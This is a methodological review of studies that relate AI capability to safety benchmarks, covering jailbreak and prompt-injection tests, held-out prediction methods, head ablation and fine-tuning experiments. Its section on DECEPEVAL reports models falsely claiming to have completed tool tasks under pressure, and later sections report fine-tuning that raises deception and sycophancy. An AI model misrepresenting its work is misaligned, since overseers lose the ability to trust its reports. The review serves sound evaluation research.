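Three models with nearly the same capability score had very different misalignment safety scores: 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. The relationship between capability and safety also differed between developers.

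| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

None of these rows is reliable by itself. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. Still, the table shows how a correlation across all developers could change without any developer changing its methods. If a developer with strict safety training released several highly capable models, those models would raise the overall correlation even if capability and safety remained unrelated within each developer's models.

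A regression can allow for this by giving each group of related models its own starting level and slope. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual ability, does this for model families and warns that uncertainty intervals are too narrow without it. Six developers with four to eight models each are too few to estimate how much the slopes vary between developers.

Wang and colleagues instead resampled whole developers. Eight developers allow only 6,435 distinct draws, so they could calculate the result for every draw rather than a random selection. For the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, this gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Fisher's method, which treats the 19 models as independent, would give roughly +0.38 to +0.89. Even the wider interval is only a rough guide because it comes from eight developers.

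### The correlation that held up

The +0.72 association stayed positive in every check that Wang and colleagues ran on the point estimate, and it didn't depend on any one model. Replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from a different grader gave +0.67. The p-value for the +0.72 was 0.0005, or about 0.005 after correcting for the nine adjusted comparisons by multiplying by nine. Both p-values ignore the similarity between models from the same developer.

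Two models had no valid AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever scores the researchers filled in for them, but with both scores set to 0.90, the interval from resampling developers ran from −0.22 to +0.90.

The relationship is also less informative than its size suggests, because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. When two tests designed to measure similar behaviour agree, researchers call it convergent evidence. This agreement is a good reason to believe that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance, but it doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety was only +0.13. The relationship also doesn't identify a capability that makes models safer, because the researchers had already adjusted for capability.

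When the jailbreak test used only one template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the test's correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation to +0.72.

### Different scores from the same answers

How researchers score a test can matter as much as which models they include. A model's answers on R-Judge can yield at least four scores, including recall, balanced accuracy and F1. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags. Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, while F1 combines recall with the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

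| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU (20 models) | Adjusted correlation with misalignment safety (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Recall | +0.40 | −0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.19 |
| F1 | +0.76 | −0.29 |

A model that flags everything has perfect recall and zero specificity, so a model can easily score well on one and badly on the other. F1, the official score of R-Judge, rewards flagging everything. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though they did distinguish between safe and unsafe records.

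Researchers must also choose how to score invalid answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 valid answers to InjecAgent's 300 items. Its robustness was 32% on those 116, but would be 12% if every invalid answer counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. Stronger models tended to give more valid answers (a correlation of 0.55), so the scoring choice can change how capability appears to relate to safety.

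Different benchmarks disagree even more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. Kendall's W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a version of Llama-8B fine-tuned on maths problems was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent.

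But with few models, researchers can also read too much into differences between outcomes. *HarmProfile* (2026) found that capability correlated at 0.55 (p = 0.018) with the diversity of models' harmful output and at 0.35 (p = 0.149) with its harmfulness. The paper suggests that safety training may limit how harmful the output is more than how varied it is. The p-values imply a panel of about 18 models, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.55 from one of 0.35 with any confidence.

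### Phone agents that do no harm because they can't act

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments when the agent's next action could be safe or unsafe, and could score 684 of them automatically. In one example, a user asks the agent to download a song and the app shows a page requiring a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also does no harm, but only because it failed to do anything useful.

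This gives several outcomes to compare with capability, which Tang and colleagues measured as success on ordinary phone tasks. They report that capability had a correlation of 0.906 with the share of moments at which the agent took any relevant action, safe or unsafe, which they stress is "not a safety result". Its correlation with conditional safety, the share of relevant actions that were safe, was only 0.239. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

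The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, has a large effect on that conclusion. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was 26.7%, while the other seven ranged from 47.9% to 62.9%. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, with and without AutoGLM, gives:

| Outcome | All eight agents | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Took any relevant action | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Took the safe action | 0.62 | 0.77 |
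| Did not take the unsafe action | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Conditional safety | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Among the seven stronger agents, capability correlates strongly with every outcome. When the eighth, AutoGLM, is included, the correlation ranges from almost nothing to 0.91, depending on how the outcome is defined. AutoGLM failed to do anything useful at 71.5% of the moments, so it looks very safe if the outcome is the absence of harm. It also looks fairly safe on conditional safety (66.7%), but that score comes from an unusual selection of moments. When it had to ask the user for confirmation, it either asked or did nothing relevant, and it never took the unsafe action. When it had to refuse a harmful instruction, two thirds of its relevant actions were unsafe. An agent's conditional safety therefore depends partly on which situations it can handle.

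Seven or eight agents are too few to show which column is closer to the truth. But Tang and colleagues also tested the problem with counting harmlessness as safety in an experiment that doesn't depend on the correlations. They removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments and ran five models on them. The models looked safer by a simple count of harmful actions, since the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of failing to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

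### Deception in tool use and in coding

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine recent models misrepresented their work, for instance by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool had reported that it didn't exist. Each of the 1,532 tasks had a neutral version and an induced version, which introduced a condition such as a deadline, a reward or a lack of checks. Another language model judged whether the agent had been deceptive, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

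More capable models generally deceived less in the induced version of the tool-use tasks but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. Xu and colleagues describe both patterns from a plot and give no correlation coefficients. They also used a different capability benchmark for each type of task, so the contrast may partly reflect the choice of benchmark.

The deception rates suggest that the two outcomes differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of induced tool-use tasks and 22% of induced coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 36% and 68%. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two rates is about −0.13, so no capability score could have a rank correlation above about 0.66 with both. The upward tendency in coding may depend heavily on two related models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which both deceived in more than 64% of induced coding tasks. No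 other model exceeded 44%.

In long tasks with many steps, four of the nine models deceived in more than 97% of the induced versions, which leaves little variation for capability to explain. Rates in the neutral versions varied widely, from 1.5% to 58%, but the models ranked quite differently. Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate in the neutral versions, at 3%, and the highest in the induced ones, at nearly 100%. A regression on the neutral rates would therefore reveal very little about which models deceive under pressure.

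## Held-out tests: predicting models the regression has not seen

A held-out test checks how well a regression predicts results for models it wasn't fitted to, while a correlation from a panel describes models that researchers have already tested.

Two common measures of success are the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual scores, and the rank correlation between the two. Both are hard to interpret without a baseline. The held-out R² has one built in:

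R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − m_i)²

Here ŷ_i is the prediction for held-out model i, and m_i is the average outcome of the models in the fit. A regression that predicts only as well as that average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Predicting from a single general capability score is a stricter baseline. If a regression on ten selected capabilities doesn't predict better than that, the test gives no reason to think those ten matter individually. Even a regression that beats both baselines may rely on the wrong capabilities.

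### The lasso on 14 models and 44,238 questions

Song and colleagues show how much worse a regression can do when it has to predict a new model. Their method, PACE, predicts agent performance, not safety. They had scores for 14 models on four expensive agent benchmarks:

- GAIA: questions that require web browsing and other tools
- SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs
- SWE-bench Multimodal: fixing bugs whose reports include images
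- SWT-bench: writing tests that expose bugs

The predictors were individual questions from the 19 cheap benchmarks. The table of scores that they analysed had 14 rows and 44,238 columns.

They compared PACE with a lasso and with a ridge regression refitted on the 100 questions that had the largest coefficients. The table shows averages over the four agent benchmarks, with errors in percentage points. The held-out results come from leave-one-out cross-validation.

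| Method | Error in sample | Error held out | Rank correlation in sample | Rank correlation held out | Pairs of models ordered correctly, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.51 | 5.69 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Ridge | 0.82 | 5.16 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 81% |
| PACE | 2.88 | 3.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 84% |

The lasso's in-sample results are almost useless for judging how well it predicts new models. On SWE-bench Verified, its in-sample error rounded to zero, but its held-out predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual scores. The average error of those predictions was only 2.82 points despite the poor ranking, because the 14 models have similar scores on that benchmark.

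With the strongest lasso penalty that Song and colleagues tried, the predictions had no rank correlation with the actual scores and were off by 7.49 points on average. Ignoring the cheap questions altogether would probably give a similar error, so 7.49 points can serve as a rough baseline. The best lasso reduced that error by about a quarter, and PACE reduced it by about half.

Measurement noise may explain part of the lasso's poor result. With 13 training models, the lasso can keep at most 13 predictors, and each predictor is the score on a single question, which a model may get right by luck. Ridge and PACE spread the weight over 100 questions, so luck averages out. A lasso on the 19 benchmark averages might have done better, but Song and colleagues did not report one.

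### How PACE selects its questions

PACE judges each question separately before it fits any regression:

1. For each question, calculate the rank correlation between the training models' answers and their agent scores. Its absolute value is the question's relevance.
2. Find the main dimensions along which the training models' answers vary, and calculate how much each question contributes to them. This is the question's leverage.
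3. Build one set from the questions with the highest relevance and another from those with the highest product of relevance and leverage, for a total of 100 questions.
4. Reduce each set to a few dimensions and fit a regression on them.
5. Take a weighted average of the two predictions.

The first three steps avoid estimating thousands of coefficients at once. A question's relevance depends only on the models' answers to it and their agent scores, so near-duplicate questions don't compete as they do in the lasso. PACE also tries to reduce the noise in the agent scores by resampling each benchmark's tasks 300 times and fitting the regression to all 300 versions of each model's score.

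Song and colleagues correctly repeated the selection of questions in every round without using the held-out model. But they also used held-out validation to choose PACE's settings, such as the number of dimensions, the sizes of the two sets and the weights in step 5, and they did not describe a separate inner loop for this. The 14 models that produced the final result may therefore also have been used to choose the settings.

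If 20 combinations of settings are equally good and their average errors across the same 14 models correlate at 0.8, a rough calculation suggests that the one with the lowest measured error will look about 17% better than it is. A true error of 4.6 points would appear as 3.8. The choice of how many questions to use is less of a concern, because the error stayed between 3.3 and 4.1 points for every total from 25 to 500, and the headline result doesn't use the total with the lowest error.

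The comparison with ridge is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Song and colleagues reported ridge at whichever penalty gave the lowest held-out error, which favors ridge. But its average error fell steadily from 8.83 to 5.18 points as the penalty rose to the strongest they tried, so an even stronger one might have closed more of the gap.

Without the resampled scores, PACE's average rank correlation dropped from 0.81 to 0.66, below ridge's 0.76, although its error of 4.57 points was still lower than ridge's. The drop is surprising because fitting 300 versions of a score by minimising squared error gives the same coefficients as fitting their average, and for GAIA that average should differ from the original score by only about 0.2 points. However, using 300 versions can weaken the penalty, because the software may count the errors 300 times and the penalty only once. Much of the improvement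 from resampling may come from this change in penalty strength rather than from better handling of noise.

Fourteen models are also too few to measure a rank correlation precisely. If the models are independent, a correlation of 0.81 on a single agent benchmark has a 95% interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.94. The elevenfold rise in the lasso's error is strong evidence that it overfits, but there is only weak evidence that PACE ranks new models better than a well-tuned ridge regression.

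### Visual puzzles that predict text-only coding

The questions PACE selected for SWE-bench Verified show that useful predictors can be a poor guide to the skills involved. Although the benchmark contains only text, 63 of the 100 selected questions came from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one of web pages. Only seven tested code generation. For SWE-bench Multimodal, which contains images, PACE selected just 25 visual questions.

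Song and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why the visual questions predict well. Most of the 14 models can already do basic code editing, so coding questions hardly distinguish between them, while visual questions separate the strongest models sharply. The selection therefore reflects which questions are difficult for this group of models. It does not show that better vision makes a model better at fixing text-only bugs.

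Chance could also have produced many of the selections. If 44,238 independent questions had nothing to do with agent performance, about 100 would still correlate with it at 0.77 or more across 13 models. Real questions are related to one another and to general ability, which is probably why PACE predicts as well as it does. Song and colleagues present the selection as a profile of the skills each agent benchmark requires, but they warn that the weights on individual questions may be unreliable.

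The same problem would be more serious with a safety outcome. If scores on visual puzzles predicted which models refuse harmful requests, a developer could use the scores to screen new models but would not learn from them how to make a model refuse.

### When learned weights do worse than a plain average

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, tested 18 speech-processing models on 40 tasks with about 16,000 examples. They wanted to estimate a model's average score over all the tasks from a small subset of examples. For each subset size, they ran 300 tests, each time developing the estimate on 12 models and checking it on the other six.

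With 50 random examples, the plain average had a correlation of 0.86 with the full result. Ridge regression, which learned a weight for each example from the 12 models, lowered the correlation to 0.79. Trying 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one with the lowest validation error gave 0.80. This search beat the plain average with subsets of ten examples but did worse at every size from 20 to 200. Gan and colleagues suspect overfitting.

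Their problem favours the plain average because a random sample of a benchmark already gives a fair estimate of the whole benchmark. Cheap questions don't have that advantage when the outcome is agent success or a refusal rate. Still, the result suggests comparing PACE with a regression on each model's average across the cheap benchmarks, which Song and colleagues did not do. That baseline would be hard to beat, since a similar average explained 77% of the variance in a held-out benchmark in Zhu's study of twelve capability benchmarks.

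### A toxicity test that predicts reward-model quality

Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. A reward model starts from an existing language model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) asked which starting models work best. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. The outcome was accuracy at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, whose four categories are ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

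They had 33 benchmark scores for each of 40 chat models, plus training measures such as the number of parameters. This gave about 35 predictors, slightly fewer than the number of models. But they also considered squares, cubes and products of the predictors, which would raise the total to about 8,400. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the settings of an elastic net, each time fitting it to 36 of the models and predicting the other four. They then refitted it to all 40.

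The final regression kept five predictors: two coding benchmarks, a test of instruction following, the number of parameters, and ToxiGen (a toxicity test). Ahrabian and colleagues point out that these roughly match the categories of RewardBench, with ToxiGen corresponding to safety. The match is reassuring but easy to find after the fact, since most sets of five benchmarks would include something related to coding or chat. They don't report whether the regression keeps the same five predictors when a few models are left out.

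On average, the regression's ranking overlapped with the true top five to ten models 18% more than the best single benchmark's ranking did. However, the final regression had been fitted to the same 40 models, so this appears to be an in-sample comparison. The single benchmark had no fitted coefficients, so it could not overfit in that way.

### How the error falls as models are added

Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, measured how prediction improves with the number of training models, n. They used ridge regression to predict a model's score on one image-understanding benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows the mean absolute error on the held-out models, in percentage points.

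| Benchmark to predict | 1 training model | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 11.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| BLINK | 11.9 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| ScienceQA | 16.8 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| TextVQA | 21.1 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 | – |

With one training model, the regression can only predict that model's score for every other model. Training on 16 models roughly halves the prediction error, even though there are almost as many predictors as models. Going from 16 to 64 models lowers the error by another 16–24%, but going from 64 to 128 lowers it by at most 5%.

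Most of the error that remains at 128 models must come from something other than the size of the panel. The other benchmarks may not measure everything that the target benchmark requires, or the relationship may not be linear. For a safety outcome, I expect the curve to level off at a higher error relative to the spread between models, because capability scores contain no direct information about a developer's refusal policy. With 40 predictors instead of 14, the curve would probably also take more models to level off.

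### Predicting attack success from similar models

The one study in this group with a safety outcome doesn't use capability scores. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted how often attacks succeed against a model from how similar its answers are to those of other models. The outcome was the success rate over 2,622 prompts, and the panel had 79 models from at least 20 providers. Their method works as follows:

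1. Send every model the same small set of prompts.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers get similar numbers.
3. Calculate the average distance between each pair of models' answers.
4. Place the models on a map with eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Predict a new model's attack success from that of its nearest neighbours on the map.

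They also combined this prediction with a direct estimate, the share of the small set of prompts that succeeded against the new model. In each of 200 random splits, they trained on 50 models and tested on the other 29.

With 50 prompts, the combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. But with 50 prompts, the method put 73% of its weight on the direct estimate. The map alone scored 0.87, and its predicted success rates were less accurate than the direct estimates.

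The map was most useful with few prompts. With five, its average error was 3.1 percentage points lower than the direct estimate's, and the combined method's was 4.9 points lower. With 50, the combined method's advantage was only 0.2 points, so data from the other 78 models add little for a developer who can run that many attack prompts.

Harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues suggest that the map reflects a model's general behaviour more than its weakness to a particular attack. It could also reflect which models share training data or a developer. Helm and colleagues compared their method with the average success rate of the same provider's models, and the combined method did better once it had a few prompts. So the map contains information beyond which provider made the model, but the test doesn't show how well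 it would work for a provider missing from the training data.

The table compares the studies. For Gan and colleagues and Helm and colleagues, n is the number of models used for fitting.

| Study | n | Predictors (p) | Outcome | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 14 | 44,238 questions | Agent success | Lasso | Rank correlation 0.46 |
| Song and colleagues | 14 | 44,238 questions, reduced to 100 | Agent success | PACE | Rank correlation 0.81 |
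| Gan and colleagues | 12 | 50 random examples | Average over 40 audio tasks | Ridge | Correlation 0.79 (plain average: 0.86) |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 40 | About 35, before powers and products | Reward-model accuracy | Elastic net | 18% more overlap with the top models, apparently in sample |
| Ok and colleagues | 64–128 | 13–14 benchmarks | Another image benchmark | Ridge | Error of 3.9–10.2 points |
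| Helm and colleagues | 50 | Answers to 50 prompts, on an eight-dimensional map | Attack success | Nearest neighbours and direct estimate | Precision-recall area 0.94 |

None of these studies fits a sparse regression of a safety outcome on a capability profile with p above n.

### Leaving out developers

With leave-one-out and random splits, the training data may include models closely related to the held-out ones. In PACE, 11 of the 14 models shared a developer with at least one other model. When Song and colleagues held out Claude Opus 4.6, the training data included Claude Opus 4.5.

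Large panels can contain even more closely related models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each of 1,018 models by the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 texts, and predicts benchmark scores from these probabilities. This panel is much larger than one of 14 models, but p is still about ten times n. The nearest neighbour of Llama-3-8B is a copy under another name, with almost identical probabilities, and nine of its ten nearest neighbours have "Llama-3" or "Llama3" in their names. If a random split puts the copy in the training data and the original in the test data, the regression is effectively tested on a model it was trained on.

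Leave-one-developer-out validation is stricter because it holds out all of a developer's models together. None of the studies in the table used this split. With it, PACE would have had eight validation rounds instead of 14.

Holding out all of a developer's models is a harder test partly because it leaves less training data. In the panel of 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested, leaving out OpenAI would remove six. To separate the effect of the smaller training set from that of an unseen developer, a researcher can also remove six random models at a time and compare the errors. If the error is much larger when the six come from one developer, the regression's predictions depend on similarities between models from the same developer.

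The best split depends on what the regression is for. A company that wants to predict safety outcomes for its own next model can reasonably keep its earlier models in the training data. A regulator that expects models from new developers should hold out all of a developer's models together.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

A forward-in-time split fits the regression to models released before a certain date and predicts the later ones. This split comes closest to how a developer or regulator would use the regression. In similar tests, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, and Kearns predicted the top 20% of models from the rest.

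Of the studies in the table, only Ok and colleagues report a test on newer models, and it tests a choice of benchmarks rather than a regression. They used the 132 oldest models on a public leaderboard to choose the five of 14 benchmarks whose average best reproduced the ranking on all 14. On the 55 newer models that had enough scores, the average of those five had a rank correlation of 0.989 with the full ranking.

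This was an easy test, because the five benchmarks are part of the average they have to reproduce. On the older and newer models together, a random set of five reached about 0.97. The chosen set ranked the newer models about as accurately as the older ones, but its advantage over other sets shrank. It was the best of all 2,002 possible sets on the older models and better than 88% of them on the newer models alone.

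With a small panel, a forward-in-time split leaves very few models to test. If a researcher fits a regression to the 13 oldest of 18 models and predicts the other five with a rank correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99, so even a weak negative relationship remains possible.

Wang and colleagues added models to their panel in stages, which allows a rough version of this test for safety, with models split by when they were added rather than by release date. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.45 in the first 21 models but +0.07 in the 19 added later. A line fitted to the first group would therefore have ranked the later models' safety slightly less accurately than random guessing.

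## Experiments: choosing the observations instead of collecting them

Researchers can make many variants of one model, and choose how they differ, by disabling parts of it or training it further on different data. They don't have to wait for developers to release more models. Maths and coding scores rise together in released models, but a researcher can weaken maths in one variant, coding in a second, both in a third and neither in a fourth, so that the two abilities are uncorrelated across the four. If the researcher assigns the changes at random, any consistent difference in behaviour is an effect of the changes, at least in that model.

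Statisticians have long run such experiments in industry and agriculture. Screening experiments are used to find the few factors that matter among many, and a screening design is supersaturated if it has fewer runs than factors. *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery* (2023) proposes choosing supersaturated designs so that the lasso will find the right factors and the signs of their effects.

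But a good design doesn't make up for very few runs. *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) reports simulations with 18 runs and 22 factors, 14 runs and 24 factors, and 12 runs and 26 factors, which are close to the size of a panel of AI models. All three kinds of optimised design gave similar results. The lasso with leave-one-out cross-validation found the most real effects but also produced the most false positives. Variants help mainly because researchers can make a hundred or more of them.

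### Switching off attention heads at random

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model on which a capability depends. Those parts were attention heads, small units in each layer that pass information between positions in a text. Compressed sensing is the signal-processing name for recovering a sparse list of numbers from few measurements. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the steps were:

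1. Draw 100 random sets of heads, each containing 2% of them, or about 20. Balance the sets so that every head appears in about the same number of them.
2. For each set, switch off its heads by replacing their output with zeros, and test the model on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.
3. Fit a lasso that predicts the score from which heads were off.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, switch off only those, and test the model on all of GSM8K and on four general benchmarks.

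Here each row of X is a test, with a 1 for every head that was switched off and a 0 for the rest. Each coefficient is the change in score from switching off one head. The number of tests, n, is 100, and the number of heads, p, is 1,024. The table shows the results for maths in all six models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Heads | Tests | GSM8K score before | Change with five heads off | Change on general benchmarks |
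|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 100 | 78.5 | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 200 | 65.7 | −40.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 200 | 32.9 | −22.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 100 | 45.8 | −23.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 100 | 82.6 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | 200 | 63.5 | −31.7 | −0.7 |

Switching off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by only about 6 points. Switching off the five selected heads also lowered its score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so they don't just affect one benchmark. For code, the drops ranged from 7 to 49 points. Bair and colleagues also tested rhyming and swearing. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a single head reduced the number of swear words by 82%, although they measured this on only 12 prompts.

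The lasso may well include wrong heads in its top five, but in step 4 the researchers can switch those heads off and see what happens. A study of released models has no equivalent step, because nobody can remove "coding ability" from 18 models to check a coefficient.

Bair and colleagues found that switching off some heads, which they call universal, damages nearly everything, and they removed these heads from the lists before reporting results. This filtering partly explains the small losses on general benchmarks. The researchers also conclude that capabilities are more localised in larger models, because those models lose more points, but larger models often start with higher scores. The smallest Llama lost 69% of its maths score and the largest lost 52%. On rhyming, the smallest lost more even in points.

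The random method also saves fewer tests than it appears to. Switching off each of the 1,024 heads separately and taking the worst five lowered the maths score by 47.9 points. The random method lowered it by 40.6 points with 100 tests and by 52.4 with 300. However, Bair and colleagues recommend first trying three numbers of tests with three shares of heads to switch off, then keeping the best combination. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 tests, which is more than testing every head once.

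### Why random sets suit the lasso

Guarantees such as restricted isometry are easiest to prove when the entries of X are independent random draws, and here the researcher can draw them that way. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) analyses random tables of zeros and ones like this one. It uses a related condition, the null space property, which roughly means that any change concentrated on a few coefficients must change the outcomes.

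Suppose every head is off in exactly two of the 100 tests, chosen at random. Then 96% of pairs of heads are never off together, and their columns correlate at −0.02. Nearly all the other pairs are off together once and correlate at 0.49, still below the average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks. Wainwright's formula gives about 31 tests for finding two relevant heads among 1,024 and about 75 for finding five. These estimates are probably too low for rare on/off changes, but 100 tests is at least plausible.

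In this design, about 19% of heads would still share both of their tests with another head, and no regression could tell those heads apart. Using more tests or switching off more heads at a time would reduce this overlap, but switching off too many at once breaks the model. Medical laboratories face a similar trade-off in group testing, where they mix samples from several people into one test. As *Sub-Gaussian Matrices on Sets* (2020) explains, they keep the pools small because too many samples would dilute each other.

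If each test switches off too few heads, some heads may never be switched off at all. For example, if each head had an independent 2% chance of being off in each test, about 13% of heads would never be off in 100 tests. Balancing the sets helps prevent this. Abdalla (2021), in *Robust Sparse Recovery with Sparse Bernoulli matrices via Expanders*, works out how rare the 1s in a random table can be before recovery needs more than the minimum number of measurements. Abdalla proves that rare 1s don't always require extra measurements, contrary to what earlier results had suggested.

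### Heads that work together

The regression assumes that the effect of switching off several heads is the sum of the effects of switching off each one. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes an earlier method that makes the same assumption. That method also disables random parts of a model and fits a linear regression.

Suppose removing either of two heads has no effect, because the other compensates, but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. If each is removed independently in 2% of tests, both are removed in only 0.04% of them. This would almost certainly never happen in 100 tests, so the lasso would give both heads a coefficient of about zero, even though the removals were random.

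The two most important maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B seem to overlap in the opposite way. In one run, switching off the top-ranked head alone lowered the score by 28.1 points. The search that tested heads one at a time ranked a different head first, which suggests that head's effect is at least as large. If the two effects added up, switching off both heads would lower the score by about 56 points or more, but Bair and colleagues report a drop of about 35. The maths computation probably needs both heads, so losing the second matters less once the first is gone. This explanation fits an earlier study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that one of the heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

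The coefficients can still rank the heads despite this kind of overlap, because each head's is large and negative, but they can't predict the effect of removing both. Even the ranking was unreliable with 100 tests. On average, only one of the lasso's top two heads was also among the top two found by testing heads one at a time.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) models such combinations directly. It fits decision trees to the results of random removals and then extracts the important interactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, and accounting for them let the researchers remove more heads than they could with a lasso. Bair and colleagues found that their simpler method did about as well with 300 tests as ProxySPEX did with 500. But Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 tests for each group of three layers, ten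 times as many as ProxySPEX had in this comparison.

### Fine-tuning models into misbehaviour

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, produces variants that differ in behaviour relevant to safety. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code alone, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is hard to measure because fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a model that has forgotten a fact may look as if it is lying about it.

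Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each, which gave 104 variants. Most of the datasets contained bad advice or wrong answers on one subject, such as law, medicine or maths. They tested every variant for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and left out questions on the subject of its training data. They then compared each variant with its starting model:

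shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For instance, before fine-tuning, Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers 70% of the time on the deception questions. Fine-tuning added about 12 of a possible 30 percentage points, so its shift was roughly 0.4.

Developers' refusal policies are a problem for every study of released models. Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes most of the policy's influence, because the policy affects the rate both before and after fine-tuning.

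### Lost ability or a change in disposition?

Alongside behaviour, Domingues and colleagues measured the change in capability on three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K and IFEval (instruction following). They were most concerned about four behaviours that they judged by comparing an answer with a reference, because a model that has become less capable could fail those tests without any change in its disposition. They checked for this in two ways.

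First, they correlated the shift in each behaviour with the change in capability. Second, for 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. Training was otherwise the same, so a shift that appears only with the bad answers must come from their content. The 13th dataset, insecure code, had a looser control with mostly different prompts.

| Behaviour | Correlation with change in capability | Average shift, bad answers | Average shift, good answers |
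|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The negative correlations mean that models that lost more capability tended to misbehave more, but even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The controls give stronger evidence that lost capability doesn't explain the misbehaviour. Variants trained on bad answers lost 1.4 points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.1. For that 1.5-point difference to explain the gap in behaviour, each lost point would have to raise the shift by about 0.19. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on average, which would imply a shift above the maximum of 1.

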